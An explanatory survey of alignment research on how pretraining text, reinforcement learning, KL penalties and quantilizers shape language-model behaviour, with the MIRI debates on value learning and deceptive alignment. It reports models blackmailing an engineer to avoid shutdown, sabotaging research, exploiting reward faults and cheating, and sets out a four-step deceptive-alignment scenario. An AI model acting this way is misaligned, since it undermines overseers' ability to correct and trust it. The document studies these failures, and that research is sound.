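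Byrnes cautions that a model can generalise from human text in ways that are not human, as when users find strange prompts that make it ignore its safety training. He adds that much of the text is fiction or raw data and doesn't record how people behave. He also warns that imitation would explain less of a model's behaviour if developers used much more RL, even though they often penalise the model for moving far from its pretrained version.

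### Simulated characters and language agents

A model that has learned from millions of writers has no single human to imitate. In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus suggested thinking of a base model as a simulator and the people in its text as characters it simulates. A base model can continue a letter from a nurse or a swindler, just as the laws of physics allow both to exist without favouring either. Applying the orthogonality thesis, Janus argued that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goal, up to the limit of its own ability. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what a base model wants until a prompt or further training has selected a character.

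Some later evidence fits this picture. Anthropic's researchers found that language models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional company to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the company's Claude 4 models did this. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the test required the model to act on its own, reading emails and using tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to act in such a story, probably from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the character of Claude and did not fully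 extend to everything the model could write.

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini made a more optimistic argument based on "language agents", programs that call a language model repeatedly to plan and act. Such an agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Its owner can write "get the coin" instead of inventing a reward for it, and can read the plan before the agent carries it out. They argued that this eases the problems of badly specified rewards, goals that generalise wrongly, and systems that nobody can interpret, and concluded that language agents significantly reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe.

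That conclusion applies only if developers build advanced AI this way and the written goal actually guides the agent. If the agent's model has acquired aims of its own, or writes plans that differ from what it will do, reading what it writes gives less protection. The argument is strongest for an agent whose model has learned almost entirely by prediction. It weakens when developers train the whole agent to succeed at tasks, because that training rewards success whether or not the written plan was honest.

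### Stories about AI in the training text

Human writing includes many stories about murderous computers and a large technical literature on how AI systems might deceive their makers. If a model learns from this writing how an AI behaves, the warnings could help cause the behavior they describe. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several language models from scratch. They name Janus's essay among the writings that inspired the work.

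Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which is small by current standards. The researchers trained each one on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model's text was ordinary, and another's was text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. They trained two more on ordinary text plus invented articles, lectures, stories and other documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The invented documents for one of these models described AIs that behaved badly when the stakes were high, while those for the other described AIs that behaved well in the same situations and explained why they had rejected the bad option. In further versions, the invented documents appeared only near the end of training.

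The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with one good option and one bad one. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Some scenarios matched the invented documents, and others came from a textbook that the researchers had not used to write those documents. They then gave all the models the same training as chat assistants and repeated the test.

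| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, matching scenarios (%) | Bad choices, textbook scenarios (%) | Matching scenarios after chat training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Bad AIs added only at the very end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Good AIs added only at the very end | 1 | 1 | 9 |

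The good examples had a large effect, which extended to the textbook scenarios and mostly remained after chat training. The figures after chat training are for models given an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI, perhaps because a model whose training text never shows an AI resisting temptation has no example of how to do so. However, they lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

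The evidence about bad examples is less clear. A model that guessed at random would choose the bad option half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent may show little more than confusion. Bad examples at the very end of training had a definite effect, which partly remained after chat training. But the model that had read about bad AIs throughout training behaved better after chat training than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. The models also only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

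In the same study, long fictional stories had much less effect than short documents about AIs in difficult situations. The stories included *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to add a steadfast AI companion, and many similar books. Most of a novel's text describes scenery and characters other than the AI, and these books seldom dealt with the kinds of decisions in the test.

At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues had better results with fiction. They trained the base models behind two versions of Claude on invented documents about Claude's "constitution", which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs that lived up to it. Many of the stories were about ordinary but difficult conversations, and they described the AI's thoughts as well as its actions. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories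 was meant to be about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later RL that rewarded harmless behaviour.

Another of their experiments suggests that reasons matter more than examples of correct behaviour. They trained Claude on conversations very similar to their tests, in which the assistant refused to act unethically. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the training conversations also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for giving in would contain none of that reasoning.

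OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training of an assistant. One copy of the model was trained on about 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three were then trained to reason, partly through RL on tasks with checkable answers, and received no safety training. On multiple-choice scenarios like those in the documents, the copy trained on good AIs still scored best and the one trained on bad AIs worst, as expected. In more realistic chats, those two copies scored about the same, and both did as well as or better than the third. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three did not differ significantly on average.

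OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have helped in chats by making the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behaved. The result is compatible with Anthropic's, because the two companies used different documents, and Anthropic's later RL rewarded harmlessness while OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions. But it does suggest that a better starting point can fade if later training doesn't reinforce it.

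The documents a model has read can also determine what it learns from ambiguous training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on which documents they had read beforehand. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined how robust this effect is, using an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One model read documents about AIs that followed a charter of fair rules, and another read about AIs that maximised profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable, so the examples couldn't show which motive was right.

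The CoinRun agent faced the same kind of ambiguity, but had no knowledge from which to infer the goal its designers meant. In this experiment, the documents resolved the ambiguity. When the two motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the first model's examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

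The documents also had less effect when RL replaced training on examples. In a version of the experiment with another model that didn't reason before answering, the documents raised charter-following by 34 per cent when followed by training on examples, but by only 8 per cent when followed by RL. Baines and colleagues studied a simple invented world and ran most conditions only once, and they acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. Still, errors in 2 per cent of the training examples are quite likely in practice, and a model's own statements about its values would not have revealed the change.

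Associations that a model learns from ordinary text may be harder to change than those it learns from invented documents. When RL teaches a model to cheat on its tasks, the model can start to misbehave in unrelated situations too, perhaps because people who cheat in human writing often do other bad things. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent this by first training models on documents that described such cheating as acceptable. The models came to speak well of cheating, but they still became broadly misaligned after RL taught them to cheat. Telling the models during RL that cheating was acceptable did prevent the misalignment. The paper found that documents could predictably shape later behaviour when they introduced a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an existing one.

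## How much reinforcement learning changes a pretrained model

After pretraining, companies that make chatbots train them further with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program supplies the reward by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. Both methods push the model towards whatever scores best, and how much of its human-like behaviour survives depends on how hard they push.

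### The KL penalty

Developers often restrain this training with a KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. The training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the model before RL and π is the model after it. The divergence between them is

KL(π, π₀) = Σₓ π(x) × ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

This is zero when both models give every output x the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to outputs that the old one rarely produced. The number β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the old model.

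Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the best possible model under this objective looks like:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

π* gives each output its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z, where r is the output's reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that π* maximizes the objective by rewriting the objective as β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). Training can't change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*.

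The formula has the same form as Bayes's rule for updating beliefs. A doctor using the rule starts with how common each disease is, then multiplies that by how likely the disease is to produce the patient's symptoms. In the formula, the base model supplies the starting probabilities and the reward acts as the evidence. A smaller β gives the reward more weight.

Suppose a base model gives a good answer 30 per cent of the time, a poor one 69.9 per cent, and an answer that exploits a fault in the reward 0.1 per cent. Their rewards are 1, 0 and 3. At β = 1, multiplying each probability by e raised to the power of its reward gives 0.3 × e¹ = 0.815, 0.699 × e⁰ = 0.699 and 0.001 × e³ = 0.020, which add up to 1.535. Dividing each by this total gives the second row of the table.

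| | Good answer (%) | Poor answer (%) | Exploit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 69.9 | 0.1 |
| β = 1 | 53 | 46 | 1 |
| β = 0.5 | 67 | 21 | 12 |
| β = 0.25 | 9 | 0.4 | 90 |

Moderate training makes good answers more than twice as common. Under stronger optimisation, the base model's habits no longer protect the user. Below a β of about 0.35 the exploit is more common than good answers, and by 0.25 the model is close to a pure reward maximiser.

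An agent trained from scratch lacks even this protection. If it started out equally likely to give each of the three answers, it would choose the exploit 84 per cent of the time under the same formula at β = 1. With the same rewards and β, the language model chooses it 1 per cent of the time, because people rarely write anything like the exploit.

With no penalty, the model that best meets the objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues point out that this happens even if the reward is perfect. For example, a model rewarded for good stories would end up telling only one story. They conclude that RL is a poor framework for thinking about how developers adjust language models. But their formula describes the end point of ideal training, and a real run may stop well short of it or never approach it.

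### Quantilizers

In 2015, years before developers applied RLHF to language models, Jessica Taylor of MIRI had proposed another way to stay close to human behaviour. MIRI explained the motive in the 2016 talk on machine learning, with its example of a sandwich-making robot. An ordinary plan might succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. To reach 99.9999 per cent, the robot might have to stop people from switching it off. A safer robot would use the ordinary plan and not search for a better one, which MIRI called mild optimisation.

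Taylor's version, the quantilizer, starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser that can choose only among actions the person might take.

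MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a post announcing the idea, gives its main guarantee. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. The quantilizer keeps a slice of the distribution with total probability q, discards the rest, and scales the slice up until its probabilities add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so if no harm is negative, the total can grow by at most the same factor.

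A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the top-ranked 10 per cent of the probability in the base model above. The exploit takes up 0.1 percentage points of that slice and good answers take up the other 9.9, so the quantilizer gives the exploit 1 per cent of the time and a good answer 99 per cent of the time. If the exploit does 100 units of harm and the other answers do none, expected harm rises from 0.1 to 1, exactly the tenfold limit. At q = 0.001, the exploit fills the whole slice, so the quantilizer always gives it.

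The size of the reward makes no difference to a quantilizer, which uses only the ranking. If the reward for the exploit were 30 instead of 3, the model with a KL penalty would use the exploit almost every time even at β = 1, while the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still use it 1 per cent of the time.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out what the guarantee requires. Suppose designers know only that the trusted actions do limited harm on average, and that the score may overstate an action's value but not greatly understate it. Then no other method offers a better guarantee than quantilization. Any method that might take an action the demonstrators never take could do unlimited harm. But if the score can also greatly understate an action's value, the quantilizer may discard actions with large benefits, and only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

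Carey also tried the method on three simple control tasks and games with misleading rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, though the aim was to travel. An ordinary RL agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play beat the RL agents in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation in the robot task but did somewhat worse than it in the other two.

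Quantilizers give less protection on long tasks, and MIRI warned that they do badly in repeated games. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes ten choices can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. The method also depends on which distribution is trusted. A base model is a natural candidate, but it has learned from text by swindlers as well as by honest people.

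### Optimising a learned reward too hard

The worked example predicts that quality should rise and then fall as a model is optimised harder against a faulty reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold reward.

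It rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For RL the results fitted the curve

gold reward = d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a measures the early gains and b measures how quickly errors in the reward eat into them. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so training could go further before the gold reward peaked. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

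Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. This method is close to a quantilizer, because no answer can become more than n times as likely as before. The limit slows the damage but doesn't prevent it when n is large. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve also fits results from methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model.

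The KL penalty did less than one would expect from its formula. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it let the model score higher on the faulty reward at a given divergence, but not on the gold reward. Its effect was much like stopping training early, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise concludes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance.

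How far a developer can safely go depends on how much people have told the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the possible improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further divergence brings no reliable gain and risks exploiting errors in the reward. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, again with a large model in place of human judges, and the predicted dependence on M fitted well. Ignoring constants, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they leave open whether a full RL run follows the same law.

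The penalty can also fail completely if the reward's errors are extreme enough. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives 100,000 points to an answer the base model produces once in a million tries, and the usual reward is near zero. A new model that gives this answer once in a thousand tries, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 100 without being any more useful. Its divergence from the base model is only about 0.006, so with any ordinary β the penalty is tiny compared with the gain in reward.

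Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The failure is possible when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to an answer's true quality, weakening the penalty can instead raise true quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. The best string they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so the failure doesn't seem to be a danger for reward models like these. Kwa and colleagues worry more about future sources of reward, since heavy tails are common in real-world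 quantities. They also doubt that errors are unrelated to quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Counting the work in bits

In RLVR the penalty is optional, so something else may have to keep the model close to human text. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that later RL mostly selects among behaviours the model already has. He expects RLVR to use most of its computing power to generate attempts and to make relatively few changes to the network.

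In his example of the difficult proof, pretraining supplied 95 per cent of the bits and all the later RL adds only 8.2, where each bit is a doubling of probability. If training rewarded a harmful habit as strongly as it rewarded the proof, the same 8.2 bits could raise the habit's probability from 0.1 to 30 per cent. In the worked example, the exploit's rise from 0.1 to 90 per cent takes just under 10 bits.

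Counting bits for a single answer also hides how small changes add up over a long task. Suppose one mistake ruins a 100-step task. If RL raises the chance of getting each step right from 90 to 99 per cent, it adds only 0.14 bits per step, but the chance of finishing the whole task rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 37 per cent. The slight improvement at each step would look like a new ability to someone who saw only the results of whole tasks.

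### New abilities or better selection

Researchers usually test whether RL adds abilities by giving a model many attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Byrnes's pretrained model, with a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the proof on each attempt, would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If a base model can match its RL-trained version when both have enough attempts, RL has probably made the model more likely to find solutions it could already find.

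In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better than base models on the first attempt at tests in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but that base models overtook them when the models were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

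RL can reduce pass@k, the share of problems a model solves within k attempts, by concentrating on what already works. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. After RL it solves the easier problem 90 per cent of the time and the harder one never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11 to 45 per cent, but with 200 attempts the base model would almost certainly solve both problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a milder case with a 14-billion-parameter model. RL raised its first-attempt score by 2.1 points, while the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

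Part of the apparent gain from RL comes from finishing within the limit on an answer's length. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty RL-trained models with the models they started from, all of which could already reason at length. When that limit was tight, 82 per cent of the change came from how often the model finished within it. On problems where RL had helped under a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original models scored 44 per cent under that limit and the RL-trained models 68 per cent, but the original models scored 80 per cent with 64,000 tokens. When models had enough tokens to finish, RL mostly made them more reliable. Problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points.

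RL still does more than make a model's most likely answers more likely. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose score on hard contest problems rose from 10 to 19.3 per cent with RL. Sharpening the base model's own probabilities brought no gain on those problems. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL-trained model's next token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This replaced about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent. Changing a few tokens can therefore redirect a long piece of reasoning, even when the base model writes the rest.

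The methods a model can choose between during RL may come from its earlier training. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small model to solve artificial arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or both, then applied RL with harder problems. Models trained on only one method levelled off at 50 to 60 per cent, because each method suits only one type of problem. Models trained on both learned to choose the right one and reached at least 95 per cent. RL also made the methods more reliable on longer problems, but no new method appeared.

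If RL just selects among behaviors the base model already has, that is only somewhat reassuring for alignment, because selection can make a bad behavior common without teaching the model anything new. The base model could already produce the exploit in the worked example before RL began, and it can also write like a swindler.

Some results suggest that RL can go further, especially with agents. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent for knowledge tasks, and after three rounds the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than its base model's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts is a small number, since the base models studied by Yue and colleagues often needed many more to catch up. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RL on problems made by joining two simpler ones scored 69 per cent on problems made by joining three, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary RL.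 Krishnamurthy and colleagues would count such gains as improvements to an existing strategy, so the dispute is partly about what counts as new.

A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that RL mostly selects among existing behaviours on tasks where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. That would fit most of these findings. It would also make the studies of small models weak evidence about leading systems, whose developers apply far more RL to longer and harder tasks. Yue and colleagues themselves expected that more RL, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might give models abilities that their base models lack.

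## Why MIRI researchers doubted that language models solved the problem

MIRI's researchers would have had doubts even about a language model trained without RL, because they thought a machine could know exactly what people value without being motivated by it. MIRI's technical agenda used humans as an example. Natural selection gave people a sex drive because sex leads to children, but people who learn this don't start objecting to contraception.

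### Barnett's challenge

By 2023 GPT-4 gave sensible answers to most moral questions and usually did what its users meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He agreed that they had never expected an advanced AI to misunderstand human values. But he thought GPT-4 came close to solving a different problem, which was to produce a function people could consult to score outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. An AI's understanding alone would not give designers such a function, because the AI might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or keep quiet. With GPT-4, anyone could describe an outcome and get a reasonable verdict. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about its verdicts.

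Barnett could cite MIRI's own writing. In an old essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. Soares had said that the first difficulty with the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* was everything its objective left out. He had also written in "The Value Learning Problem" that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

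Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. The essay about wishes was one step in a longer argument. Because human values are complex, a designer has to get a lot of detail into the machine's preferences, not just into its model of the world, and this is harder and more dangerous than getting in a single bit of information.

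Others in the discussion restated the dispute in terms of program length. Once GPT-4 exists, a designer can replace a long definition of human values with a short instruction to ask GPT-4 what is good. Someone on MIRI's side replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is also short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger would be slower than the AI and know little about its situation, while a language model built into the AI could use everything the AI knew.

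Soares's stronger objection was that a model's judgements might not stay sound if a superintelligence searched for the outcomes the model rated highest, even if the model could work out whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. The reward models that Gao and colleagues tested failed in a similar way. GPT-4's judgements are far better than those models', but nobody has shown that they would stay sound under a search by something much cleverer than GPT-4.

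Barnett asked Soares to name a kind of moral judgement that people could make but models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with the indirect methods that alignment researchers later proposed, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. He admitted this would only loosely test the ability he had in mind.

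Both sides conceded some points. Yudkowsky called the prominence of language models "a small update in favor" of success, because human sentences might play a central part in a machine's thinking, but he considered the opacity of deep learning a huge update in the other direction. Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, said that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, and that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment. Soares agreed that humanity would not be completely foreign to a language model, though he didn't recall anyone relying on the claim that it would be.

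Barnett wrote a year later that his wording had been careless, but he had not changed his mind. He now said that many people on LessWrong around 2015 had expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal rigidly to its extreme, but that current language models mostly do what the user meant.

MIRI's writings partly support both sides. Its researchers distinguished between understanding what people want and being motivated to do it. Soares wrote in the abstract of his paper on value learning that a machine that understood its designers' intentions might not act on them. But MIRI's researchers also treated specifying values as a serious problem in itself, and language models have made that problem easier, at least up to the standard of an ordinary person's judgement. Soares thought most of the difficulty lay in getting a powerful machine to pursue any chosen goal at all.

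### Whether training corrects values

Bensinger argued that training is likely to produce knowledge more reliably than good values, because reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs. A machine that reasons poorly about chemistry will make wrong predictions, and the same fault will probably spoil its work in medicine and economics. But a machine that doesn't care about people can be just as good in all three fields as one that does.

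Bensinger imagined trying to build a very capable AI that wants to make as much diamond as possible. If it came to want digits of pi instead, and believed that making diamond for its trainers was the best way to get them, it would behave exactly like the intended AI, so training would not correct it. If it acquired only part of the goal, such as a liking for carbon, training would put no extra pressure on it to acquire the rest. He thought abilities were different, because getting better at some video games tends to help with others.

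A commenter, 1a3orn, replied that trainers decide which mistakes training corrects. If half the training examples concern right conduct, training will correct bad conduct just as it corrects mistakes in chemistry. The corrections also become more detailed as the machine learns, so a machine that has learned never to lie can later learn that it may lie to Nazis.

This reply is right about behavior that trainers can see and judge, and it helps explain why chatbots follow instructions as well as they do. It doesn't address the machine whose goal is digits of pi, because that machine behaves faultlessly in training. But Bensinger's example shows only that training could fail to remove such a goal, and doesn't estimate how often one would arise.

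Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not share them. Vojta Kovarik, who largely agreed with MIRI, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the problem had always been making powerful AIs care robustly, with no competing aims, even in new situations and under much stronger optimisation. He said he would be more hopeful if developers could, without relying on separate filters, build models that users couldn't trick into ignoring their safety training.

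### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky also doubted that a network trained on human writing would be much like a human. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) observes that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. A writer who picks 89 and 97 only has to multiply them to get 8,633. A network predicting the list sees 8,633 before the primes, so it has to find the factors, which becomes much harder as the primes get larger. Similarly, scientists learn their results from an experiment, but a network reading their paper has to predict the results from the earlier sections.

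In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a person makes up a string of nonsense words ending in "mongo", which takes no skill. A mind that had read everything this person ever posted might give "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent, for a penalty of 1.6 under the usual training rule. A mind that gave it one chance in a million would get a penalty of 13.8. Training therefore favours the better predictor, no matter how far its abilities exceed the speaker's. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress, who can reproduce a character's mistakes without being prone to them herself.

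The examples show that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. Yudkowsky's further conclusion, that it would be surprising if GPTs thought the way humans do, is less well supported. A later reviewer of the essay pointed out that its title is about what GPTs are, while its argument is about the task that trains them. The reviewer added that human life also rewards more intelligence than anyone has, so a task can have no upper limit on the intelligence it rewards and still produce human thinking. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023) makes the more cautious claim that a system can predict something well without working in a similar way to it.

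Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, thinks the image of the actress is misleading. A person who expects something to happen still has to decide what to do about it, based on what they want. In Byrnes's account of pretraining, a network's forecast of the next word becomes the word it writes, with no such decision in between. The difficulty of prediction alone is not evidence of a hidden agent with its own aims, though a model that doesn't work like a human mind might still behave strangely in situations unlike anything in its training text.

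### Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a machine trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would let everyone die. An imitator that did both would be imitating people extremely badly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well. They therefore think that anyone who predicts disaster has to justify every step carefully. They examine six arguments for disaster and reject them all.

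One of the six arguments comes from a short post by Yudkowsky. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, a machine that can simulate a person making plans must have a part that can plan. That part will discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, and will do so.

Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan fairly well but a little lazily, and hardly ever consider seizing all the world's resources, so a machine can predict them without containing a perfect planner. Making a plan is also different from carrying it out. Suppose the machine is predicting a man who wants to manufacture computers and who can send emails and use a bank account. Its planning part works out which emails would get the computers made. This produces no computers, because the plan is only values in memory that help the machine predict what the man will do. If a developer connects the machine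 to a real email account, its messages will have real effects, but they will still be the messages it predicts the man would send.

Deceptive alignment is harder to dismiss. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that training will not change it, and intends to pursue some other goal later. Hubinger and colleagues described the possibility in "Risks from Learned Optimization", with examples that involved RL agents. For an imitator, the argument runs as follows:

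1. Part of the network becomes an agent with a goal of its own.
2. The agent believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training alters it according to its outputs, and that its outputs will affect the world once people start using the network.
3. It therefore makes sure that the network imitates people well during training, to keep its own goal intact.
4. After training, it uses the network's outputs to pursue that goal.

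Until the last step, the network makes the same predictions as an honest imitator, so the training data don't favour one over the other.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that the agent would acquire the beliefs in step 2. To help with prediction, it needs to understand only the computation it belongs to, which runs from some text to a forecast. It has never observed its own choices affecting anything outside that computation. Believing in a lasting world that its outputs will one day change complicates its model without improving any forecast.

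They also doubt that the agent could protect itself in step 3. The network must contain a part that computes what a person would do, and in training the agent's only useful contribution is to approve that part's answer, a task so simple that Cohen and Hutter remark a rock could do it. Training adjusts the whole network to improve its predictions, so it would tend to repurpose the agent's share of the network for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. The agent can approve the answer or spoil it, but neither choice stops the adjustments. Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to degrade even if it shares its parameters with the part that imitates people, much as a network that can identify both pictures and music would get worse at music after further training on pictures alone.

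They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends partly on how future networks are designed. Their opening argument also has a gap, because an imitator that seized power would be imitating terribly at that moment but could have an excellent record, and a low average penalty, until then.

Experience with pretraining has so far supported Cohen and Hutter. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger reports that training on prediction alone has continued to produce predictors rather than agents, even after substantial scaling. He lowered his estimate of the risk from pretraining from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent, though he still considered other parts of alignment unsolved. Cohen and Hutter think RL agents that plan over long periods could well cause human extinction, so their reassurance applies more to a base model than to a chatbot trained with a great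 deal of RL.

### Pope on the space of minds

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent, challenged Yudkowsky's broader view in 2023. In a podcast interview, Yudkowsky had compared the space of possible minds to a giant sphere, with all humans in one tiny corner. The image suggests an artificial mind could be almost anywhere in the sphere and would probably be very unlike a human one.

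Pope answered that we can infer little about the minds engineers will build from the size of the space of possible minds. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, yet cameras produce recognisable scenes. Pope thinks workable training methods are similarly restricted in what they produce. Researchers have tried many ways of building AI, and few have worked well. Human brains and language models both learn mainly by prediction, with some reinforcement, even though the models' designers mostly weren't trying to copy the brain. The training data narrows the range of likely minds further, because most of it is human writing.

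Yudkowsky had also said that it would be hard to get an AI to copy a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope saw no reason to build a machine that cared only about strawberries, since human values don't form that way either. Developers have many examples of people following instructions and acting on ordinary human values. They could train an AI on those examples, then tell it to copy the strawberry, just as the best AI for writing poems is a general language model asked to write one.

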